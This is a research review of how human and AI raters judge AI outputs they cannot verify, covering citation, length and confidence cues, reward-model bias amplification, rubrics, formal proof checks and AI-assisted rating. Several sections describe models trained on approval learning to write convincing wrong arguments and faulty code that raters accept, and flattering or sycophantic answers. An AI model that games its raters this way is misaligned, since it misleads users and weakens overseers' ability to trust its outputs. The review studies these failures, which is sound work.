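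In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea, assigned at random from topics they had chosen. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on their results. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

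| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 ideas, this final difference could be due to chance.

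Some of the drop may be luck, because ideas with unusually high scores tend to score lower when new people review them. The AI ideas in the follow-up started with an average excitement score of 5.65, slightly above the averages of 5.18 and 5.45 for the two full sets of AI ideas in the first study. But that difference is small compared with the later drop of 1.76 points.

The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before the experiments, they often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. One reviewer liked an AI idea because it proposed a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced this expensive study with automatic scoring, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made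 this kind of replacement for six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas did not change the main result.

People who rate a chatbot's research plan, business strategy or software design are in the same position as the first group of reviewers. They see the plan but not what happens when someone tries it. Scores given before the experiments mostly predicted later scores poorly, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative.

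Today's models are much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gap may have changed. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark, compares AI proposals with papers that researchers later published. Among ideas that appeared only in the AI proposals or only in the papers, experts who didn't know the source rated the AI ideas as less feasible and less likely to succeed. These experts, at least, seem to have considered more than novelty. But they were again judging proposals that nobody had carried out, so some of the AI ideas may have been better than they thought.

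### When experts agree about a proposal

When research has no results yet, evaluators often use agreement among experts as their standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the proposal that experts preferred in 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the model's score is at the edge of what chance would usually produce. *rTaste* (2026), a related benchmark, describes the AI judges in *TASTE* as little better than chance.

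The human figure measures agreement, not accuracy. Suppose two experts are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is:

p² + (1 − p)²

Two experts who agree on 77% of pairs could each be right about 87% of the time if their errors are independent. But if both are drawn to proposals that sound exciting, they could agree just as often and be right much less often.

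AI judges may err in a different way, by approving too much. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the open model Llama 3.3 70B accepted every proposal that experts considered sound but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but wrongly rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. The model is older, but the result shows why a company should check how often a judge catches bad work as well as how often it recognizes good work.

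### Two errors that can add up

Experts may penalize good work because it is unfamiliar and give too much credit to work that only looks new. These errors don't necessarily cancel out, because they can affect different answers.

Suppose an unusual idea deserves a 7, and an ordinary idea with an impressive new name deserves a 6. Raters have trouble following the unusual idea, so they give it a 6. They give the ordinary idea a 7 because its familiar methods are easy to follow and its name makes it seem original. The average score is still the correct 6.5, so a company that checks only averages would see nothing wrong. But the raters prefer the worse idea, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn to score impressive new names highly.

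The evidence that experts give new ideas too much credit is currently stronger than the evidence that they give too little, at least for AI ideas that raters can read but not try out. Si and colleagues compared scores for the same ideas before and after a test, while the novelty penalty in the grant competition depends on statistical adjustments. But both errors could be common. Si and colleagues didn't separately measure how unusual each method was, so they can't tell whether reviewers undervalued the few truly unusual ideas.

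To find out which error dominates, researchers would need to carry out a random sample of ideas, including ones that raters disliked. They would also need to separate ideas with unusual methods from those that only use unusual language, without relying on the raters' impressions of novelty. Raters are penalizing unfamiliar work if the ideas with unusual methods do better than they expected, and giving too much credit for unusual language if the ideas with nothing else unusual about them do worse.

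Reviewers with the same habits should not judge the final results. If they dislike unfamiliar methods, they may mark them down both before and after the experiment, which would hide the penalty. A measured improvement on a task or a successful replication would be a better standard. Grant records are less useful here because funders rarely learn what rejected projects would have achieved. Li's method of tracing rejected applications to later papers helps, but it misses ideas that the applicants abandoned.

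Researchers would also have to consider how large the successes are, not only how often they occur. Suppose one in 20 unusual ideas produces a result worth 100 and the rest produce nothing, while every ordinary idea produces a result worth 4. A rater who predicts each unusual idea will fail is right 95% of the time. But the unusual ideas are worth 5 on average, so a funder who follows that rater's advice will choose the less valuable projects.

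## What goes wrong when people rate AI outputs they cannot check?

When raters can't tell whether an answer is right, they often judge it by something they can see, such as how confident it sounds or how many sources it cites. A reward model can learn the same preference from their ratings, and training can then produce answers that sound more confident or cite more sources but are no more correct. There is reasonable evidence for each of these steps, but the best-known demonstration of the whole process has serious flaws.

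### Experts answering another field's questions

The clearest comparison of experts inside and outside their fields comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions and tried to make them impossible to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with, or working towards, a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes on average. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

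According to the commentary *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, the outsiders were doctoral candidates in other subjects. Comparing them with the experts is therefore close to a test of how working outside one's own field affects accuracy. Both groups answered the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the gap in accuracy, and both had advanced training, so general ability probably explains little of it.

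Correcting for guesses makes the gap look larger. If people know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess the rest, their accuracy is:

k + (1 − k)/4

An accuracy of 65% implies that k is about 53%, and an accuracy of 34% implies that k is 12%. By this rough measure, the outsiders had less than a quarter of the specialists' usable knowledge, even with access to the web.

The gap would be smaller on ordinary questions, because GPQA's questions were designed to be too hard for outsiders. Measuring the gap on GPQA's popular "Diamond" subset would be a mistake, because its 198 questions are ones that both expert checkers got right and most outsiders got wrong. Answering a question also differs from choosing between two written answers. A written explanation might help an outsider notice a mistake, but it might also persuade them that a wrong answer is right.

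Even so, the result looks much more like the findings in medicine than those in forecasting. GPQA's specialists knew things that an intelligent outsider couldn't learn in half an hour.

AI systems have since become good at these questions. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 85% of the Diamond subset correctly, and newer models are stronger. A rater from another field who disagrees with such a model on this kind of question will usually be wrong. The model still makes some mistakes, but the rater has little chance of finding them.

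Training in the right field isn't always enough either. In *Tampered ML* (2026), 92 people compared original designs for machine-learning experiments with tampered versions and tried to pick the originals. Most had taken graduate courses in machine learning, and nine were expert contractors. They picked the original in 123 of 210 pairs and the tampered design in 73, and called the other 14 unclear. Leaving out the unclear pairs, they were right 63% of the time, a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

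The true figure for serious flaws may be higher, because this first choice was mainly meant to make people study both designs before they learned which one had been changed. They also later decided that some of the changes weren't valid flaws. But raters who compare two research plans are in much the same position, except that nobody tells them afterwards where to look.

### What raters judge instead

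Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors in AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group to give the same texts an overall score. A refusal to do the task, which anyone can see, lowered the overall score the most. Factual errors take work to find, and they lowered the score much less.

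The researchers then told the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the texts themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text was assertive. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own checks may not have been neutral, but this is the kind of error one would expect from people who can't easily look things up.

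Citations can have a similar effect. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes from members of the public, who asked a question and compared answers from two anonymous AI systems that could search the web. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. They added the numbers of supporting and irrelevant citations to the Bradley–Terry formula and found nearly equal coefficients, 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. On the study's normalized scale, a one-unit advantage in either kind gives an answer about a 57% chance of winning.

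These are only correlations, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may be better in some other way. But voters could have opened the cited pages, and their choices suggest that many didn't.

Researchers seem harder to impress with extra citations or length. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected researchers' votes comparing answers to questions about research literature. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* reanalyzes 12,249 of these comparisons. When an answer's lead in citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. A similar increase in its lead in variety of sources raised the chance by 1.8 points, and length had no clear effect.

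Expertise may not be the only reason for the difference. SciArena removes bold text and bullet points, which can sway voters, and gives both models the same papers to work from. Raters also sometimes judge specialist material by its citation count. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that when one literature review had many more citations than the other, the number of citations almost decided the vote.

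AI judges also rely on cues. In the reanalysis of SciArena's data, four open models judged the same pairs of answers without being able to open the sources. All four favored varied citations more strongly than the researchers did. When one answer's citations were one standard deviation more varied than the other's, its chance of winning rose by 5.2 to 7.5 points with these models, compared with 1.8 points with the researchers. Two of the models also strongly favored longer answers. A company that replaces its raters with an AI judge may therefore be replacing one set of cues with another.

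*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which raters were also more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's stated beliefs. If a user says a drug is safe and the rater doesn't know whether it is, an answer that agrees may seem more helpful.

### How a cue becomes a habit of the model

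These cues are all reasonable to use at first. Suppose 80% of a model's right answers sound confident, compared with 40% of its wrong ones. A rater who can't check the facts sees one right and one wrong answer, picks the more confident one, and flips a coin if they sound equally confident. Only the right answer sounds confident in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs, and only the wrong one does in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. The other 44% are coin flips, so the rater picks the right answer 48 + 22 = 70% of the time.

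The reward model then learns from these choices that confident answers are better. It may exaggerate the pattern, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found for several other features. The paper examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

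Bharadwaj and colleagues then rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, changing as little else as possible, and compared the reward models' choices with those of new human raters. When the added feature was jargon or vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Across all five features, more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the reward models' preference, so a slight tilt in the original data had become a strong preference that people didn't share.

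Next, the developer trains the language model to get high scores, which magnifies even a small bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) represents the strength of this training by a single number, here called t. In the standard theory, training changes the odds of writing answer B instead of answer A as follows:

odds after = odds before × exp(t × (rB − rA))

In the earlier example, 60% of raters pick the worse answer, B, because it sounds more confident. The reward model scores B 0.41 points higher, and exp(0.41) is about 1.5. If the model started out equally likely to write either answer, it will write B 60% of the time at t = 1, matching the raters, but 88% at t = 5 and 98% at t = 10.

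Finally, confidence stops working as a cue once nearly all of the model's answers sound confident, whether right or wrong. Raters who relied on it are now guessing on almost every pair, and their accuracy falls from 70% to about 50%. If the company collects new ratings at this point, they will contain much less information than the first batch, and nothing in the raters' behavior will reveal this, because they judge exactly as they did before.

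Removing one misleading cue may only shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes in this experiment.

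Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out a shift of this kind. They recommend measuring several features in the answers the model writes after training, because testing the corrected reward model on old answers may miss the new problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that leading reward models still have biases, including towards overconfidence and agreement with the user.

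Preference training can also remove faults. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, studied answers that offer comfort in place of practical help, for example to someone who has just lost a job and asks what to do first. In one open model, OLMo-2, the share of answers with this fault fell from 52.3% before preference training to 13.8% afterwards, on problems that were both distressing and practically constrained.

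A judge doesn't need special knowledge to notice that an answer about losing a job contains no practical steps. That may be why preferences helped here, and it suggests the harm depends on whether judges can see the fault. They are more likely to miss a fault that looks like a virtue, such as a wrong dose in a neat explanation.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to observe the whole process with real raters. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.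 The researchers compared the ratings of outputs that the models produced before and after training.

They used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares AI systems. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

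| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before | Raters' error rate, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task, but the raters approved their outputs more often. In the first row, the raters ended up less accurate than a coin flip. They don't seem to have become careless, since they earned more for correct judgments and spent about as long on the new outputs as on the old ones. On the reading task, they also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence.

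The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of that in the three minutes allowed. These raters could read the texts but didn't have time to check the answers properly. More time might help much less for raters outside their field, as GPQA's outsiders found.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found major problems in the code. On the reading task, the code cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. It also left the texts out of the reward model's input, so the reward model could not check whether answers were correct. Training therefore had almost no way to make the language model more accurate. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same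 letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full texts, a newer language model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the texts evidently made a large difference.

The critics reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human ratings. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. In a longer version, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result. That result may be the more trustworthy one, but it comes from only ten raters.

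In the same version, the original team replies that they withheld the texts from the reward model to imitate human raters who don't have time to check long documents, and that cutting texts short is common in practice. The critics object that the original paper mentioned neither choice.

The critics are right that the reading experiment is a poor guide to how often ordinary training makes models misleading, because most developers would try to give both models the information they need. But the flawed setup resembles the situation of a rater who can't check an answer. The reward depended on how good an argument sounded, and training produced arguments that sounded better. When the original team instead rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. Together, the two teams' results suggest that training on approval is most dangerous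 when neither the model nor its judge can find the truth.

Something similar has happened outside experiments. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback has misled people in real products, but they attribute this to feedback from users rather than from paid raters. A user may click "like" because an answer was pleasant, while a paid rater usually has instructions to consider whether it is true.

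### Errors and differences of taste

One way to tell whether a preference for style is a mistake is to ask whether the rater would choose differently after learning the relevant facts. The kidney specialist who picked the neat explanation would presumably switch on learning that its dose was wrong, so that choice was an error. Preferring the style of one poem over another is not an error, because there is no such fact to learn.

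In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked AI models and writers from leading US fine arts programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Then 28 readers with the same kind of training as the writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose the better-written passage and the one closer to the author's style. In a second round, the AI passages came from a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on each author's complete works.

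The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which compare the odds that readers chose an AI passage with the odds that they chose a human one. Because readers had to choose one passage from each pair, these ratios exaggerate how strong the preferences were. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio is:

(p / (1 − p))²

Before fine-tuning, trained readers judging writing quality chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. This corresponds to a ratio of 0.13, which may be misread as an eightfold preference for human writing. The table converts the other early results in the same way, and the later figures are the paper's own estimates.

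| Readers | Question | Chose AI, before fine-tuning | Chose AI, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in writing | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained in writing | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General | Better written | 57% | 70% |

Before fine-tuning, the two groups disagreed about which passages were better written. Writing quality is mostly a matter of taste, and the general readers weren't wrong to like the AI's prose. Resemblance to a particular author is closer to a question of fact, and people who don't know the author's work can't judge it well. When asked about resemblance, the general readers chose the AI passage about half the time and hardly agreed with one another (0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), as expected if many were guessing. The trained readers agreed much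 more (0.58), but they may have shared an error, since similar writing programs could teach students to dislike the same things.

The trained readers may also have relied on telltale signs of AI writing. Before fine-tuning, they tended to mark down passages that an AI-detection program could recognize, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this link. After fine-tuning, the program recognized only 3% of the AI passages, down from 97%, and the trained readers came to prefer them. The writing may have improved, or the readers may have lost the signs they had used to spot weak prose, while weaknesses that show only over a whole book remained. The passages were only 450 words long, too short to show which explanation is right.

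Emotional support is harder to classify. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply to people's posts about their troubles, either as a friend or as a therapist. The friend replies more often endorsed the poster's account of events, such as who was to blame. Members of the public rated both kinds about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. When asked to look for endorsement, they found only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters agreed on.

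Missing those instances was an error by the clinical standard, but that standard is shaky because the two trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement (0.40 on the same kind of scale). A person can also be right to find a reply helpful when it takes the writer's side, since someone who has been treated badly may benefit from hearing so. Chi and colleagues did not measure how the replies affected anyone later, so they can't say which ones helped people more.

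Style is a good reason to choose between equally accurate answers. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed equally often with a human's and an AI's comments on individual sentences, but 43.9% preferred the AI annotator overall and 23.4% preferred the human, apparently because the AI's comments were better organized. This preference becomes a problem when the better-organized answer is wrong and the rater can't tell.

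A reward model can't distinguish these cases by itself. If 60% of raters choose B, it learns the same score difference whether they enjoyed B's style or believed its false claim. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement among experts can be something researchers need to understand, and shouldn't always count as noise. That is sensible for poems and some advice, but a company that treated every disagreement as taste would also preserve its raters' mistakes.

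When someone knows the right answer, a company can tell the raters and let them choose again. Raters who switch had made an error, while those who don't may value something else. If no one knows the answer, as may happen with an unprecedented output, the company can't tell whether raters agree because they share a preference or because they made the same mistake.

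## How should preference data be collected on unfamiliar outputs?

A company that wants useful ratings of unfamiliar outputs has to decide who rates each one, what to ask them and how much help to give them. Few researchers have tested these choices on raters working outside their fields, so much of the advice comes from related tasks, such as fact-checking and grading legal documents.

### Recording what raters have learned from

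A degree doesn't reliably show which cases a rater has learned from. For *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with degrees and teaching experience scored videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. One video wrongly described DNA as being copied during cell division, rather than before it. Though qualified to judge teaching, all 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

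A better record lists types of case and, for each type, how many cases the rater has handled, how recently, and how often they learned the outcome. The kidney specialist might report hundreds of dosing decisions for dialysis patients, with blood tests afterwards, but only three patients with mechanical heart valves, whose doses a cardiologist set. Keeping the record takes little effort, since raters can fill in the list once and update it occasionally. Some raters will exaggerate, as people did in Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning's experiments on overclaiming, so the list could include a few invented types of case to detect this.

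The company then has to estimate how much each new item differs from these histories. A language model could compare the two, as in Franzoni and colleagues' grant study. That would be cheap even for thousands of items, but it measures similarity of topic. A question about a valve patient uses most of the same words as one about a dialysis patient on the same drug, though the right answers may differ. Someone who knows the field should therefore list the details that change the right answer, such as the type of valve, so that the company can give them extra weight.

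### Matching comparisons to raters

The obvious next step is to send each comparison to the raters whose expertise is closest to its subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's simulation and Franzoni and colleagues' grant data both support this, but there is little direct evidence from paid raters of AI outputs.

A related method divides the work between people and an AI judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers and an AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the crowdworkers' majority vote 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the crowdworkers were right more often (71.3% vs. 60.5%). Giving them those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

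Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this on a wider range of questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* and gained only 0.4 percentage points. Their model, GPT-5-mini, was about as confident when wrong as when right, so they couldn't use its confidence to choose which questions people should answer. People were also right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which left few for them to correct.

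Routing by distance has the same weakness. If estimated distance doesn't predict which raters will be right, the company will pay for scarce experts and gain nothing. It should first check on some test items that accuracy falls as estimated distance grows.

Raters also need to be familiar with the subject of both answers in a comparison. If one answer attributes a patient's symptoms to kidney disease and the other to heart disease, the comparison needs raters from both fields, or one rater who has treated both kinds of patient. When one field covers both answers, it still helps to use raters who trained in different places, because they are less likely to make the same mistake.

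Where validity is low, as in the forecasting studies, the company can save its specialists' time by having several skilled generalists rate each comparison. It should still give a few of these comparisons to specialists, in case they do have an advantage.

### Letting raters decline

Some items will still reach the wrong rater, so raters need a way to decline them. Forcing a choice can make the data much less accurate. Suppose 40% of raters understand a comparison and pick the better answer 90% of the time. The other 60% don't understand it and pick the better answer only 30% of the time, because the worse one sounds more confident. Then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54% of choices are right, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the better answer a lead of just 0.16 points. If the second group declines, 90% of the remaining choices are right and the lead is 2.20 points.

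But raters decline less often than they probably should. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practicing lawyers judge AI-written legal documents and let them skip tasks outside their expertise. Skip rates ranged from 0% to 22% by task and averaged about 13% for tasks on business transactions. Yet about a third of the lawyers who reported their practice areas didn't list transactions. Some of them may have known this work from earlier jobs or done fewer of these tasks, but others probably rated documents outside their field. Tasks therefore still need to be routed by expertise, even when raters can decline them.

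The wording of the task and the pay also affect whether raters guess. Jain and colleagues offered their raters the option "Can't confidently assess" but asked them to try to avoid it. A company that pays only for completed choices gives its raters an even stronger reason to guess. It could instead pay a small amount for declining and watch for people who decline everything difficult. Raters should also have separate buttons for "I can't judge this" and "these are equally good", because only the second is a judgment about the answers.

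Raters who do choose should report their confidence separately from how much better the chosen answer seems. In *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), people compared two records of an AI agent at work, picked one, and marked the choice as a guess, a leaning or certain. This takes one extra click. Before using these confidence ratings, the company still has to test whether they predict accuracy.

### Overall choices and checklists

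A rater who can't check a whole answer may still be able to check parts of it. Developers often use a rubric for this, a list of criteria that each earn or lose points. Raters can instead choose which of two answers is better overall. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on 30 realistic legal tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three levels of quality by instructing it to be more or less precise, complete and thorough. Lawyers rated the documents, each using rubrics for some tasks and overall choices for others.

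| Measure | Overall choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which the document of higher intended quality won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation between the pooled ranking and the intended one | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Asking for an overall choice between two documents looks better and cheaper. But the document of higher intended quality was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who always preferred the longer document would have scored almost perfectly.

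To measure this effect, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker documents so that they were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 such pairs again. The excellent document's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split the result into an effect of length, L, and an effect of everything else, Q, both in percentage points:

share before = 50 + Q + L

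share after = 50 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. With only 12 lawyers, the true share could be from about 44% to 94%. The preference for length also isn't purely a bias, because a longer legal document may cover more of what a client needs, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker documents.

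Under this model, lawyers would choose the excellent document 57% of the time if length had no effect. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, but the comparison is rough because the second round used only some of the pairs and the rubric scores still include any effect of length. The most senior lawyers, with at least 20 years of experience, chose the document of higher intended quality only 56% of the time in the first round. They may have been less impressed by length, or have had a different idea of quality.

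The rubrics did badly partly because they rarely separated the documents. When Yang and colleagues compared the scores of excellent and intermediate documents on single criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The excellent document scored higher in 14.1% and lower in 10.5%. A different rubric might have done better, and even this one records why a document scored well, which an overall choice doesn't.

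For unfamiliar outputs, it makes sense to collect both an overall choice and answers to a few questions about errors that would change it, with the questions asked first. For the two answers about blood thinners, one question would be whether each dose is right for a mechanical valve. A cardiologist can answer that, and the kidney specialist can mark it as beyond their knowledge but still check what the answers say about kidney function. The company should also ask the model for answers of similar length. Most of the lawyers were judging work they knew, so length could have a larger effect on raters who don't know the field.

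Splitting a question into parts helps only if the parts include what matters. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide up 191 difficult questions, answer the parts it was confident about and leave the rest to people. The combined answers were more accurate than people's unaided answers by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on fact-finding, but no more accurate on three sets of questions about whether someone was being deceptive. The model's sub-questions apparently covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone. Someone who knows the usual errors in a field should therefore write the sub-questions, or at least correct them.

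### What a formal check settles

Sometimes a computer can check part of an answer more reliably than any rater. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 mathematics problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one of them, along with a construction that the other two relied on.

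Lean catches mistakes that a tired reader misses, such as sign errors. But it checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement written in code, not that this statement matches the claim in the paper. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. A natural way to write it in Lean also allows zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this version. A different mistake could make the statement much easier to prove than the real theorem, and Lean would accept the proof.

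Of about 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise; in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it described the code as formalizations of many of the proofs and promised more. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They also counted 14 manuscripts that had needed repairs, and they consider such repairs normal for new mathematics.

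The check therefore leaves the expert a smaller job. Someone who knows both Lean and the field can usually compare a formal statement with the paper's claim quickly, though Xena notes that some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Lean doesn't assess whether a theorem is important or whether the paper explains it well. A company could record the result of the check, ask an expert whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim, and ask other mathematicians which paper is clearer.

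Tests of computer programs work the same way, except that a program can pass every test and still be wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two easy tests, raters accepted more of its faulty programs. Real outcomes are harder to fake, but waiting for them or producing them is expensive. Si and colleagues had participants carry out research ideas, but a company could afford to do this only for a small sample.

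### Criticism from an AI assistant

Raters may catch more errors with an AI assistant's help, but they may also copy its mistakes. Dong and colleagues tried to measure both effects. Their 12 raters first scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, without help. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, marked how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told raters that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the deliberate errors.

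The raters' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 where the researchers hadn't changed the AI's scores. But the person who set the correct scores had read the AI's comments. The improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against reference scores based only on the raters' first round. No group scored the videos twice without help, so some of the gain may also come from practice.

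The raters disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They changed their own score 21% of the time when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of the time when it was correct, so few of them simply copied it. Having already committed to a score may have helped them avoid copying. However, the researchers kept only planted errors that someone could detect from the video alone, and raters outside their field will often face errors that take outside knowledge to detect. The AI noticed the mistake about DNA that all 12 raters missed, so its comments may be most useful where raters are least able to check them.

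The information an AI assistant shows raters also matters. Jain and colleagues tested ten kinds of help with fact-checking and found that raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Giving people this help on the sentences they judged raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. As raters gained practice, though, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help began to make their judgments worse.

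Xu and colleagues instead showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points where they were wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People had mostly learned to accept good suggestions and had not become much better at catching bad ones.

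The evidence on AI critics for code is similar. Jain and colleagues summarize a 2024 study of CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, and people working with it did no better than the model alone. Today's models are much stronger critics, which makes it even harder for a rater to add anything.

AI assistance can mislead raters even if it contains no verdict. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes three cases from those where assistance changed raters' answers the most. In one, the AI had reached the right conclusion, but raters saw only its sub-questions, some already answered, and these led them towards a wrong answer. Because the cases were drawn from those with the largest effects, they don't show how often assistance misleads raters.

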